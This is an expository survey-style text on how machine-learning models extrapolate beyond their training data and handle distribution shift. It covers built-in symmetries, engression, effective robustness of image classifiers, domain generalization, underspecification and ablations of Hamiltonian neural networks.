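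The period was unknown, so the program started with eight guesses, trained a small network for each and refined the best ones over ten rounds. Three versions of this search had errors between 0.046 and 0.050, lower than those of all the recurrent networks. However, the true period always lay within the range of the initial guesses. With a wrong period, the perceptron would receive the wrong inputs, even though they would still be within its training range.

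Equivariance applies the same idea to images. If g is a transformation such as a shift or a rotation, an equivariant network f satisfies

f(g·x) = g·f(x).

Suppose that the true function f* has the same symmetry and that the network is right about an image x. Then

f(g·x) = g·f(x) = g·f*(x) = f*(g·x),

so it is also right about the transformed image, even if nothing like it occurred in training. Its mistakes carry over in the same way.

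A convolutional layer shows how this works for shifts. Suppose the layer doubles each number in a row and adds the number to its right. The row 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 3, 7, 2, 0, 0. If the pattern moves two places to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0 and the output becomes 0, 0, 3, 7, 2. The same values appear two places further along, so the next layer receives a familiar pattern in a new place. In practice, image borders and layers that keep only every second output weaken this guarantee.

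Ordinary convolutional layers do not provide the same guarantee for rotation. A designer can add it for quarter-turns by applying the network to all four orientations of the picture and averaging the answers:

F(x) = [f(x) + f(r·x) + f(r²·x) + f(r³·x)]/4,

where r rotates the picture by 90 degrees. Turning the picture first only changes the order of the four terms. A picture turned by 45 degrees is not covered, because no number of quarter-turns brings it upright. The assumption can also be false. A half-turn changes a 6 into a 9, so a network that ignores half-turns cannot tell the two digits apart.

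Building a symmetry into a network helps it extrapolate only across the changes that symmetry covers. If the attraction between two bodies depends only on the distance between them, a network with shift and rotation symmetry built in can handle a pair anywhere in space and in any orientation. But if all the training pairs were 1 to 2 metres apart, these symmetries do not determine the attraction at 3 metres, because no shift or rotation changes the distance between the bodies.

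Counting has the same problem, because no shift or rotation turns a training photograph of 10 objects into one of 18. Shifts and rotations affect neither the correct rule, f(n) = n, nor the rule min(n, 10), so building in these symmetries doesn't favor one rule over the other. Guan and Loew's convolutional networks had translation equivariance built in and still failed on larger numbers and new sizes. Handling new sizes would require scale symmetry or suitable training data, and handling larger numbers requires a different kind of assumption, such as additivity.

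### Learning from random variation

Suppose patients absorb slightly more or less of a drug than their doctor prescribes. A patient prescribed a dose of 10 may absorb 12, and the outcome then shows the effect of 12, although no prescription in the data exceeds 10. The engression method (Shen and Meinshausen, 2025) relies on this kind of variation. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) explains the principle and extends it.

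Most regression methods assume Y = g(x) + η, where the random term η is added to the outcome, as a measurement error would be. Engression assumes

Y = g(x + η),

with the variation inside the function. Let g be increasing and let η follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that it is below 2 in 97.7% of cases. Among patients with a prescribed dose of 10, the 97.7th percentile of the outcomes is then g(12). The size of the variation need not be known in advance. The 97.7th percentile at a dose of 8 equals the median at a dose of 10, since both are g(10), and this match reveals that the percentile corresponds to two extra units.

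A network trained with squared error learns only the average outcome and discards this information. Engression trains a network T that turns an input and a random number ε into a simulated outcome, and it minimises

E|Y − T(X, ε)| − ½ E|T(X, ε) − T(X, ε′)|,

where ε and ε′ are independent. The first term draws the simulated outcomes towards the observed ones. The second rewards differences between simulated outcomes and so prevents them from all collapsing to the median. Together they are smallest when the simulated and the true outcomes have the same distribution.

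The method can extrapolate only as far as the variation extends. Of 1,000 patients prescribed a dose of 10, only one or two would absorb more than 13. The method also goes wrong if the scatter comes from measurement error, because it then treats an inaccurate reading as evidence about a higher dose. The training data provide a partial check, because variation inside g causes more scatter where the curve is steep, whereas simple measurement error causes the same scatter everywhere.

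### New combinations of familiar inputs

Šola and colleagues apply this idea to data in which only one input varies at a time, such as tests of single drugs, and predict what happens when several vary together. Every dose in a new combination may be familiar, but the combination is not. Their method, DExtrI, assumes

Y = Σⱼ fⱼ(Xⱼ) + Σₖ gₖ(βₖ·X + hₖ(ε)).

Each function fⱼ gives the separate effect of one input. Each gₖ adds a random term to a weighted sum of the inputs and passes the result through a curve, which lets the inputs interact. For example, with g(u) = eᵘ and equal weights, the effect of two drugs is proportional to eˣ¹ · eˣ², so each drug changes the effect of the other.

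If each drug is tested alone at doses up to 10, the sum x₁ + x₂ reaches only 10 in those tests, but it can reach 20 in a combination. The random term provides the information about g beyond 10. Šola and colleagues prove that the response to every combination then follows from the distributions of the single-drug results, but only under strict conditions. The interaction part must increase with ε, and no gₖ may be a polynomial, so the theorem does not cover an interaction as simple as x₁ · x₂. The proof also assumes that the distributions are known perfectly and that any small piece of a curve determines the whole curve. The sine and its Taylor polynomial from the experiments by Aguilar and colleagues both have this property, yet they are almost impossible to tell apart within the training range. How much data the method needs is an open question.

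The table gives squared errors on two collections of tests of drugs on cancer cells, scaled so that 1 equals the variance of the training responses. The first collection has 11,856 single-drug measurements for training and 358,560 combinations for testing. The second has about 1.4 million for training and 2 million for testing.

| Method | O'Neil | ALMANAC |
|---|---|---|
| DExtrI | 1.05 | 0.82 |
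| Engression | 1.48 | 0.86 |
| Additive model, no interactions | 1.68 | 0.73 |
| Linear regression | 1.76 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary perceptron | 2.52 | 0.81 |

DExtrI had the lowest error on the first collection, but its predictions were typically off by about one standard deviation of the single-drug responses. A model that cannot represent interactions did best on the second collection.

In another test, DExtrI predicted how often a classifier would make mistakes under different training settings. It was given only 39 results, from runs that changed one of five settings at a time. It had the lowest average error on seven of eight tasks, some of them by a small margin. On the eighth its error was 3.38, compared with 1.83 for engression and 2.21 for linear regression. Šola and colleagues attribute this to the settings having little effect on that task. Someone with only the single-setting results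 could not have predicted which task would be the exception.

Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, turn an input outside the training range into a new combination of familiar parts. Their method predicts the answer for x from a training example x′ and the difference Δ = x − x′. Suppose the target is x² and the training inputs lie between 0 and 10. For x = 12, the program can choose x′ = 7 and Δ = 5. Both values are familiar, since many pairs of training inputs differ by 5, but they never occurred together, because 7 + 5 is outside the range. The target can be written as

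(x′ + Δ)² = x′² · 1 + x′ · 2Δ + 1 · Δ²,

a short sum of products in which one factor depends only on x′ and the other only on Δ. A model with this structure can learn both sets of factors from familiar pairs and combine them into 49 + 70 + 25 = 144.

The method depends on the target having such a structure. For counting, the structure is x′ + Δ, and a photograph with 18 objects is one with 10 objects plus 8 more. The rule min(x′ + Δ, 10) cannot be written as a short sum of this kind, so the assumption favours the right answer. However, the method cannot reach beyond 20, because training inputs differ by at most 10. The network would also still have to recognise from two photographs that one contains 8 more objects than the other.

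### Familiar inputs or a simple rule

Counting by parts gives a network regions with familiar numbers of objects, then adds the counts with an ordinary sum. Most of the extrapolation in the other methods also comes from making inputs familiar or applying a fixed rule. Taking the remainder after division by the period, building in a symmetry and predicting from differences all replace a new input with familiar ones. Engression does this less directly, because random variation has already exposed the curve to values beyond the recorded inputs. Arithmetic units and equation learners receive unfamiliar values but apply a rule such as addition, which is the same for 3 and 3,000. Snake networks are less dependable because training still has to find the right frequency, and many wrong frequencies fit the training range.

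## How much architecture matters when real data shift

A designer who builds additivity or a fixed period into a model knows in advance how the new data will differ. Real data often shift in ways nobody specified, such as when a hospital changes its scanner, a wildlife project moves its cameras, or different people take the photographs. A well-chosen architecture might help with these shifts too, but its effect is hard to measure because a classifier that does better on ordinary images usually does better on shifted ones as well.

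### Accuracy beyond what the ordinary score predicts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two models. Model A scores 80% on an ordinary test set and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A.

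To compare the two, Taori and colleagues ask how a typical model with the same ordinary score would have done. They fit a curve β to the scores of many models that have no special protection against shifts. A model's effective robustness is then

ρ = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy).

Suppose the curve predicts a shifted accuracy of 69% for models with an ordinary score of 80%, and 81% for those that score 90%. A's effective robustness is then 75 − 69 = 6 points, and B's is 76 − 81 = −5 points.

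The curve becomes a straight line when both accuracies are converted from p to log(p/(1 − p)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%.

High effective robustness alone does not make a method useful. A classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy when the data shift, but its accuracy is never better than chance. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data when a method is added to a model. On a test with neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial inputs had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, which means that the training lowered their average accuracy on the shifted frames.

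### One line for many architectures

Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet benchmark, under 213 conditions. Some conditions were natural shifts, which use unmodified photographs from another source. For example, ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs, and ObjectNet shows familiar objects against varied backgrounds and from varied angles. Other conditions were synthetic shifts, in which a program adds noise, blur or artificial fog to existing photographs.

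For the 78 standard models, the ordinary score explained practically all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Their architectures ranged from AlexNet (2012) to the much more accurate EfficientNet (2019). The newer designs did better on the shifted photographs, but only by about as much as their higher ordinary scores predicted.

Robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. An architecture that stays accurate on noisy images may have no advantage on photographs from a new source.

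*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy on shifted data a straight line explains, after a similar stretching of the scale.

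| Training data | Shifted test data | Variation explained | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) | New images collected in the same way | 99.7% | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images from another benchmark | 99.1% | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 99.0% | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 99.6% | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Later years, worst region | 98.4% | 162 |
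| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 88.1% | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, models without pretraining | New camera locations | 53.6% | 63 |

Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 moved it along the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted data, but not away from it. Architecture still matters in these tests, because a convolutional network classifies ordinary photographs far better than nearest neighbours does, and so also does better on shifted ones. But among models with the same ordinary accuracy, architecture hardly affects accuracy on shifted photographs.

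### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified case. Each image is a list of d numbers from one of two classes, which form round clouds with centres μ and −μ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is again the normal distribution function and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a step of size s in a random direction Δ, and multiplies σ by γ. Substituting these values gives

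Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + s · θ·Δ/(γσ‖θ‖).

The last term is the only one that differs between classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy. If Δ is unrelated to θ, the two directions are almost certainly close to perpendicular when d is large, and the term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. All the classifiers then lie on nearly the same line. With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy would score 87.5% on the shifted data, and one with 80% would score 72.2%.

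The proof covers only linear classifiers, although nearest neighbours and another nonlinear method followed the same line in simulations. The condition that matters for choosing an architecture is that the weights are unrelated to the direction of the shift. A model that contains information about how the data will change violates this condition and can lie above the line.

### Where the line breaks

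The most striking exception in the experiments of Miller and colleagues is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which a model must recognise tumours. The test images come from a hospital that stains and scans its samples differently. Among models that scored 95% on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The spread remained when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model. Strong data augmentation reduced it but did not remove it. An engineer therefore could not use accuracy at the training hospitals to choose a model for the new one.

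The relationship also weakens when random noise changes each pixel of CIFAR-10 images independently. A line explained only 44% of the variation in that case, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together. This agrees with the simplified case, where a line appears if the shift stretches the clouds equally in all directions but not if it changes their shape.

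The way a test set's images were selected can also make the relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on that test set nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50, a convolutional network, got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models with a lower ImageNet score than ResNet-50 performed close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that score, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

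The relationship can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that models with higher ordinary accuracy can have lower shifted accuracy if the data are noisy and contain nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the right answer. One explanation is that a model can fit a wrong label only by using something other than the real signal, and nuisance features let it do so. Giving these features weight may do little harm until a shift changes them. In the formula above, θ and Δ are then related, so the last term can be large. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the shifted error of linear classifiers under such conditions.

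Given these reversals, the regularity that Miller and colleagues found may depend partly on which shifts researchers have turned into benchmarks. Suppose nearly all camels in the training photographs stand in deserts, and the shifted test shows camels in zoos. Models that rely more on sand will do better on the ordinary test and worse on the shifted one, so the line relating the two scores slopes downwards. If the line slopes steeply upwards on a benchmark, such shortcuts probably make little difference there, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether a model avoids them.

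### What the training data change

The models most clearly above the line were trained on different data. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match 400 million images with their accompanying text. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, but CLIP models lose only about 6. A CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet would therefore score about 69% on ImageNetV2 instead of 63%, an effective robustness of about 6 points.

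CLIP's developers had already found that the network's architecture and size did not explain the difference in robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five other explanations, including the use of language. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained the same image network on the photographs twice, once with this text and once with class labels. Both versions followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP.

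They also tried to get the robustness without a language model, using about 15 million Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce robust models. A network first learned features from the images alone, then learned to classify the 11% of photographs whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. Its effective robustness was similar to that of CLIP trained on the same collection, which scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

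More data of the same kind did not improve effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained models on between half and one thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell as the amount of data shrank, but effective robustness stayed the same. A much larger collection did not reliably improve it either. One network trained on 300 million images from Google had an effective robustness of −0.2 points on the natural shifts, while another that used the same collection gained 1.1 points.

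Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust to distribution shift mainly because its training data are more diverse. Their experiments show convincingly that the choice of data matters, but ImageNet and the Flickr collection differ in many ways, so diversity is the most plausible explanation but not a proven one.

Part of the effect may also come from the way effective robustness is defined. Models trained on ImageNet have an advantage on the ImageNet test set, because its images come from the same source as their training images. They lose this advantage on ImageNetV2, whereas CLIP never had it. Miller and colleagues observed something similar when they tested networks trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 without further training. The gap between the original CIFAR-10 test set and a newly collected one shrank but did not disappear. CLIP's web images also probably include many drawings, in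 which case a test with sketches is hardly outside its training distribution.

Further training can remove the benefit. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 or on satellite images, pretrained networks scored higher on both the ordinary and the shifted test but returned to the usual line relating the two scores. After fine-tuning on wildlife photographs, they stayed on a separate line. Miller and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned something from ImageNet's more varied camera angles that they could not learn from the wildlife training data.

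The effective robustness of many current vision-language models is hard to interpret, because outsiders cannot tell whether either test set is new to the model.

### Special training methods against plain training

A training method might add the missing assumption even if general-purpose architectures make little difference. In domain generalization, a model learns from several kinds of data, called domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and has to handle a new kind, such as sketches. Most methods designed for this problem assume that something stays the same across domains and try to make the model rely on it.

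*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such methods with plain training, which minimises the average error over all the training examples. Its testbed, DomainBed, contains seven collections of images, and the full comparison required training 45,900 networks. Every method used the same architectures and had the same number of attempts to find good settings. When the settings were chosen using images from the training domains, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the new domains, and the special methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. Under two other ways of choosing the settings, no method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average.

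Plain training also beat the best published results on four of the collections, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on pictures of office and household objects. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and in one case to more training data. All of these also improve ordinary accuracy, so the result fits the line that Miller and colleagues found.

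The results on one dataset, a collection of coloured digits, differ from the averages in an informative way. Colour helps to predict the label in this dataset, but the strength and direction of the relationship change between domains. Invariant risk minimization, one of the special methods, looks for features for which the same final classifier works best in every domain. This assumption suits the coloured digits well because it should lead the model to ignore colour. When settings were chosen using images from the training domains, however, the method scored 51.8%, compared with 52.0% for plain training. When they were chosen using images from the test domain, it scored 70.2%, compared with 58.5%. The assumption therefore helped only when data from the new domain could be used to choose the settings, which is often impossible in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept such a comparison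 as a valid benchmark for the same reason.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Several early comparisons found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, object that these studies compared small convolutional networks with much larger transformers, or trained the two kinds differently. They compared DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, with ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25 million. After 100 passes through ImageNet, DeiT-S reached 76.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 76.9%.

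Two apparent advantages of the transformer turned out to have other causes. When both networks had been trained to resist adversarial changes to the pixels, the transformer classified 40.3% of attacked images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 32.3% correctly. Replacing ResNet-50's ReLU units with the smoother GELU units that transformers use raised its score to 40.3%. Against attacks that paste misleading patches onto an image, the transformer scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%, but ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when trained with two of the transformer's data augmentation methods. One of these methods pastes part of one training image into another, so the network trains on images similar to the attacked ones.

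A third difference persisted, with the transformer doing better by 9.0 points on ImageNet-A, by 9.9 on photographs with noise, blur and similar corruptions, and by 4.7 on photographs repainted in the style of other images. Because the two networks had almost the same ordinary accuracy, these gaps are also differences in effective robustness. Bai and colleagues report that changes to the training procedure had little effect on the gaps, and attribute them to the transformer's self-attention-like architecture.

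Because of the tests they chose, this challenges the results on natural shifts less than it appears to. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so the convolutional network started at a disadvantage. The other two tests use synthetic shifts, and Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicts little about robustness to natural ones. An architecture may well be better at ignoring blur without being better at recognising objects in photographs from a new source.

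Later work also disputes the role of self-attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) found that several other features of the transformer's design make networks more robust. Transformers and convolutional networks differ in many design choices, and a convolutional network can adopt many of the transformer's. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) cautions against crediting self-attention whenever a transformer performs better. It reports that transformers, like convolutional networks, tend to rely on simple and possibly spurious features. It also found the two equally good at recognising that an image is unlike the training data, though this is a different skill from classifying such an image correctly.

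### A shift of adjustable strength

Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, found stronger evidence that architecture matters. To get realistic images with a shift of known size, which natural collections do not offer, they used a generative model that turns each point in an abstract space into a picture resembling those in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. In one test, the training pictures came from half of a sphere in this space, and the test pictures came from a half rotated by some angle.

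Friedman and Chowers define the intensity of a shift as the share of the test region that lies outside the training region. If the two regions are evenly covered halves, rotating one 45 degrees from the other gives an intensity of 45/180, or 25%. The pictures look much the same to a person, but every classifier's accuracy fell as the angle grew.

How fast performance fell depended on the model. Friedman and Chowers compared four models, ranked here from the weakest assumptions about images to the strongest: a support vector machine (an older general-purpose method), a network of perceptrons applied to image patches, a vision transformer and a convolutional network. They conclude that a strong inductive bias is crucial for robustness to this shift, and that convolutional networks tend to be more robust than other designs on their images. Doubling the number of training pictures from the same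 half of the sphere made practically no difference, but training on pictures from the whole sphere removed the drop entirely.

This study measures how quickly accuracy falls, not effective robustness. On the line from the simplified case, with α/γ = 0.7, models with ordinary accuracies of 60%, 80% and 95% all have zero effective robustness, but they lose 3.0, 7.8 and 7.5 points respectively. The convolutional network may have kept more of its accuracy partly because it was more accurate to begin with. A higher starting accuracy would be unsurprising with only 50,000 small training images, because built-in assumptions about images help most when data are scarce. An engineer with a small training set would still have good reason to choose the convolutional network, whether or not it lies above the line.

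### Unseen sizes and positions

All these tests used familiar labels, mostly object names. Schott and colleagues instead tested how well models estimate properties such as size, position and colour, including values absent from training.

They used four collections of images in which they knew every property: simple flat shapes, coloured objects in a room, artificial faces, and photographs of real objects on a robot arm. About 30% of each collection served for training and 70% for testing. They divided the images in four ways:

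- Random: the training and test images came from the same distribution.
- Composition: every value occurred in training, but some combinations did not, such as large hearts.
- Interpolation: some values between familiar ones were missing.
- Extrapolation: all values above a threshold were missing.

The 17 methods included perceptrons, several kinds of convolutional network, networks pretrained on ImageNet and methods that try to represent each property separately. One network had rotation equivariance built in. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the overall average.

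On the photographs of the robot arm, every method did much worse on the three systematic tests than on the random one. More supervision and pretraining raised the scores on average but did not close the gap. On the images of coloured objects in a room, the methods mostly handled composition and interpolation and failed only at extrapolation. Schott and colleagues suspect that they handled the first two because the floor, the walls and the object always appear in about the same place, so a network can read their colours from fixed pixels.

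The errors were surprisingly similar across architectures. On three of the collections, the models' predictions for unfamiliar values had correlations of at least 0.57 with one another, while their correlations with the true values were −0.48 or lower. To see where the predictions went, Schott and colleagues calculated

r = |prediction − training average| / |true value − training average|.

If the average size in training is 3 and a network estimates an object of size 8 as 5, r is (5 − 3)/(8 − 3), or 0.4. Nearly all the values of r were below 1, so the models erred towards the training average, as the face-counting network did.

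The errors were mostly limited to the unfamiliar property. A model that misjudged the size of an unusually large heart could usually still locate it. Given features that already separated the properties, a simple network reached an R² of at least 0.99 on new values. The difficulty was therefore in extracting such features from the image, and the methods designed to learn them did worse overall than ordinary supervised networks.

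### Whether the assumption concerns the change

These results conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of shift. Neither a convolutional network nor a vision transformer contains any information about how next year's satellite images or photographs from another camera will differ from the training data. In terms of the simplified case, their weights are unrelated to the direction of the shift, so models with similar accuracy on ordinary data also have similar accuracy on shifted data.

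The same reasoning explains why 17 methods failed in almost the same way on unseen sizes. Rotation equivariance, for example, does not help a model generalize to a new size.

The outcome is different when a method's assumption concerns exactly what changes, as with the sine and cosine features, S-DCNet's division of crowded patches and the colour correction for tumour images from a new hospital. The linear trend that Miller and colleagues found comes from general-purpose models tested on shifts they were not designed to handle, so it does not count against these methods.

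A specific assumption built into an architecture may help less when several things change at once. This may be why SS-DCNet did hardly better than plain regression when it was trained on uncrowded streets and tested on the dense crowds of ShanghaiTech Part A.

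## Choosing and testing a built-in assumption, and when data can replace it

A built-in assumption helps only if it matches the change that the model will meet, so an engineer should start from that change and not from a favourite architecture. The successes and failures of earlier methods suggest a procedure:

1. Name the quantity that will leave its training range, such as the number of objects in a picture.
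2. Find a relation that holds on both sides of the boundary. Additivity qualifies, because a total equals the sum of its parts at 5 objects and at 500.
3. Build this relation into the model, its features, its output or the program that uses it.
4. Check what every learned part will receive as input once the quantity leaves its range. Those inputs should still be familiar.
5. Hold out the upper end of the labelled range and test the model there, at several distances from the boundary and with several random seeds. A seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

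### A counter with labels up to 50

Suppose an engineer has a set of labelled photographs, each containing 0 to 50 objects, and needs a model that can count objects in photographs with more than 50. A random split would put every count in both the training set and the test set, so the test would not measure extrapolation. The engineer should instead train on photographs with up to 20 objects, use those with 21 to 35 to choose between designs, and keep those with 36 to 50 for a single final test.

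This last group must not influence any choice. For example, the best LSTM that Lan and colleagues trained by conventional means failed on strings just beyond those they had used to select it.

Suppose the counter divides each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and adds up the counts. If objects are scattered at random, about 2% of the cells contain six or more objects when the photograph has 20, and nearly half do when it has 50. The engineer can calculate this before training and choose a finer grid, or a method that keeps dividing crowded regions, but both cut through more objects.

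Testing at several distances beyond the training range helps distinguish faults that produce similar errors just outside it. On a photograph with 21 objects, a counter that never answers more than 20 is off by 1, and a counter that misses 5% of all objects is off by about the same amount. At 50 objects, the first is off by 30 and the second by about 2.5.

If a design passes, the engineer can retrain it on all the photographs, but that leaves no labelled pictures above the new training range. The test showed that the design can count to 2.5 times its training maximum, reaching 50 after training on counts up to 20. If only this ratio mattered, the retrained counter should reach about 125, still far short of 500.

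With 500 objects, each cell of a 3 by 3 grid would contain 56 on average, more than any whole photograph in the collection contains. A 15 by 15 grid lowers the average to 2.2, the same as for 20 objects in a 3 by 3 grid, but small errors then add up over 225 cells instead of nine.

The engineer can partly test this by joining ten photographs of 50 objects each into one picture with a known total of 500. This mosaic would reveal accumulated errors or a limit on the output, but not how well the counter performs on a real crowd of 500, where objects may be smaller and hide one another.

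### Equal scores, different models

Several seeds are necessary because networks with the same ordinary test score can behave differently on shifted data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. For example, no test with up to 10 objects can distinguish the counting rule n from the rule min(n, 10).

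Underspecification can occur even when the built-in assumption is exactly right. In a standard model of epidemics, β measures how fast infected people transmit a disease, and D is the number of days they remain infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate

β − 1/D.

Early case numbers therefore determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. This rate is 0.1 per day both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2. But the full equations predict that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and only about 1.5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated data from these equations and fitted the same equations to the early part. Equally good fits predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value of D determined which fit the training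 procedure found.

They then tested two groups of image classifiers: 50 ResNet-50 networks and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. Networks within each group differed only in random choices made during training, which for BiT were limited to the final training on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets, in percentage points.

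| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On some altered images, the networks' scores differed more than ten times as much as on ordinary images. Their scores on ordinary images did not reliably predict which would do better on altered ones. The larger network and its much larger training set raised accuracy but did not remove this variation.

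On ObjectNet, average accuracy hardly depended on the seed, which fits the close relationship Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data. Individual answers varied much more. Two ResNet-50 networks gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet photographs, compared with about 25% of ImageNet photographs from the same classes. Some of this disagreement was inevitable, because networks that are usually wrong can give different wrong answers.

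This variation matters in medical imaging. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting weights for the final stage of training. The copies varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The researchers found that the smaller number of images from the new camera type (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one.

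The spread between seeds also helps diagnose a failure. If ten copies of a counter all output about 20 for 40 objects, the data and the design together favour the wrong rule, and trying more seeds is unlikely to help. If some copies output 40 and others 25, the design allows the right rule but does not reliably lead to it. The engineer can then restrict the design further or add training pictures that distinguish the two rules.

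### Finding out which assumption helps

A successful test does not show which part of a design was responsible. Hamiltonian neural networks, which predict the motion of mechanical systems, are a good example. They learn one function H(q, p) of the positions q and momenta p, meant to represent the system's energy, and calculate the motion from its slopes:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Motion that follows these equations leaves H unchanged, and many researchers attributed the networks' success to this conservation of energy.

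Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* by ablation, adding or removing one design feature at a time. They compared Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, which learn the rates of change directly without assuming that an energy function exists. The systems were simulated pendulums with rigid links or springs, and the predictions ran 20 times as long as the training sequences. The Hamiltonian networks predicted the motion better, but energy conservation did not explain why. They violated conservation of the true energy just as much as neural ODEs with equally accurate predictions.

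A Hamiltonian network conserves the energy function it has learned, but training fits only the slopes of that function. A constant slope error of 0.01 adds up to an error of 1 over a distance of 100, so the learned energy can end up far from the true energy.

Hamiltonian motion also preserves areas in the space of positions and momenta, a property called symplecticity. The researchers added a penalty that pushed neural ODEs towards this property, but the penalty brought no real benefit.

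Most of the advantage came from a simpler assumption, that position changes at a rate given by velocity. A network with this built in has to learn only the acceleration. Neural ODEs with this assumption matched the Hamiltonian networks on many of the systems. The Hamiltonian networks kept an advantage mainly where angles described the system, because the energy was then a much simpler function to learn than the acceleration. The simpler assumption did not help on two further systems, a pendulum with magnets and a rotor, where the plain neural ODE did better than both alternatives.

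An engineer could run a similar ablation on the grid counter. One version would add the cell counts, another would combine them with a small perceptron, and both would train on the same cell labels. If both did equally well on photographs with 36 to 50 objects, the success would more likely be due to the cell labels than to the built-in sum.

### The cost of a wrong or unnecessary assumption

Friction and motors change a system's energy, so the equations above do not hold for most robots. Gruver and colleagues trained the networks on walking and hopping robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot. Neural ODEs with the built-in link between position and velocity, which holds with or without friction, did much better than both.

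The Hamiltonian networks already had trouble fitting the training data, so an engineer would notice the problem early. An assumption that is only slightly wrong can be harder to detect. For example, Aguilar and colleagues tested a frequency that was slightly too low, and it fitted the training range better than the exact frequency did.

An assumption that helps a model generalise can lower its scores on ordinary tests. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) compares two versions of a program that learns to draw samples from probability distributions. One has scale equivariance built in, so stretching a distribution stretches its samples to match. This version generalised better to a modified family of distributions but did somewhat worse on the family it was trained on. The paper suggests that the other version learned the scale of the training family, which helped on that family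 but hurt its performance on the modified one. An engineer who tested only on the training family might have picked the version that generalised less well.

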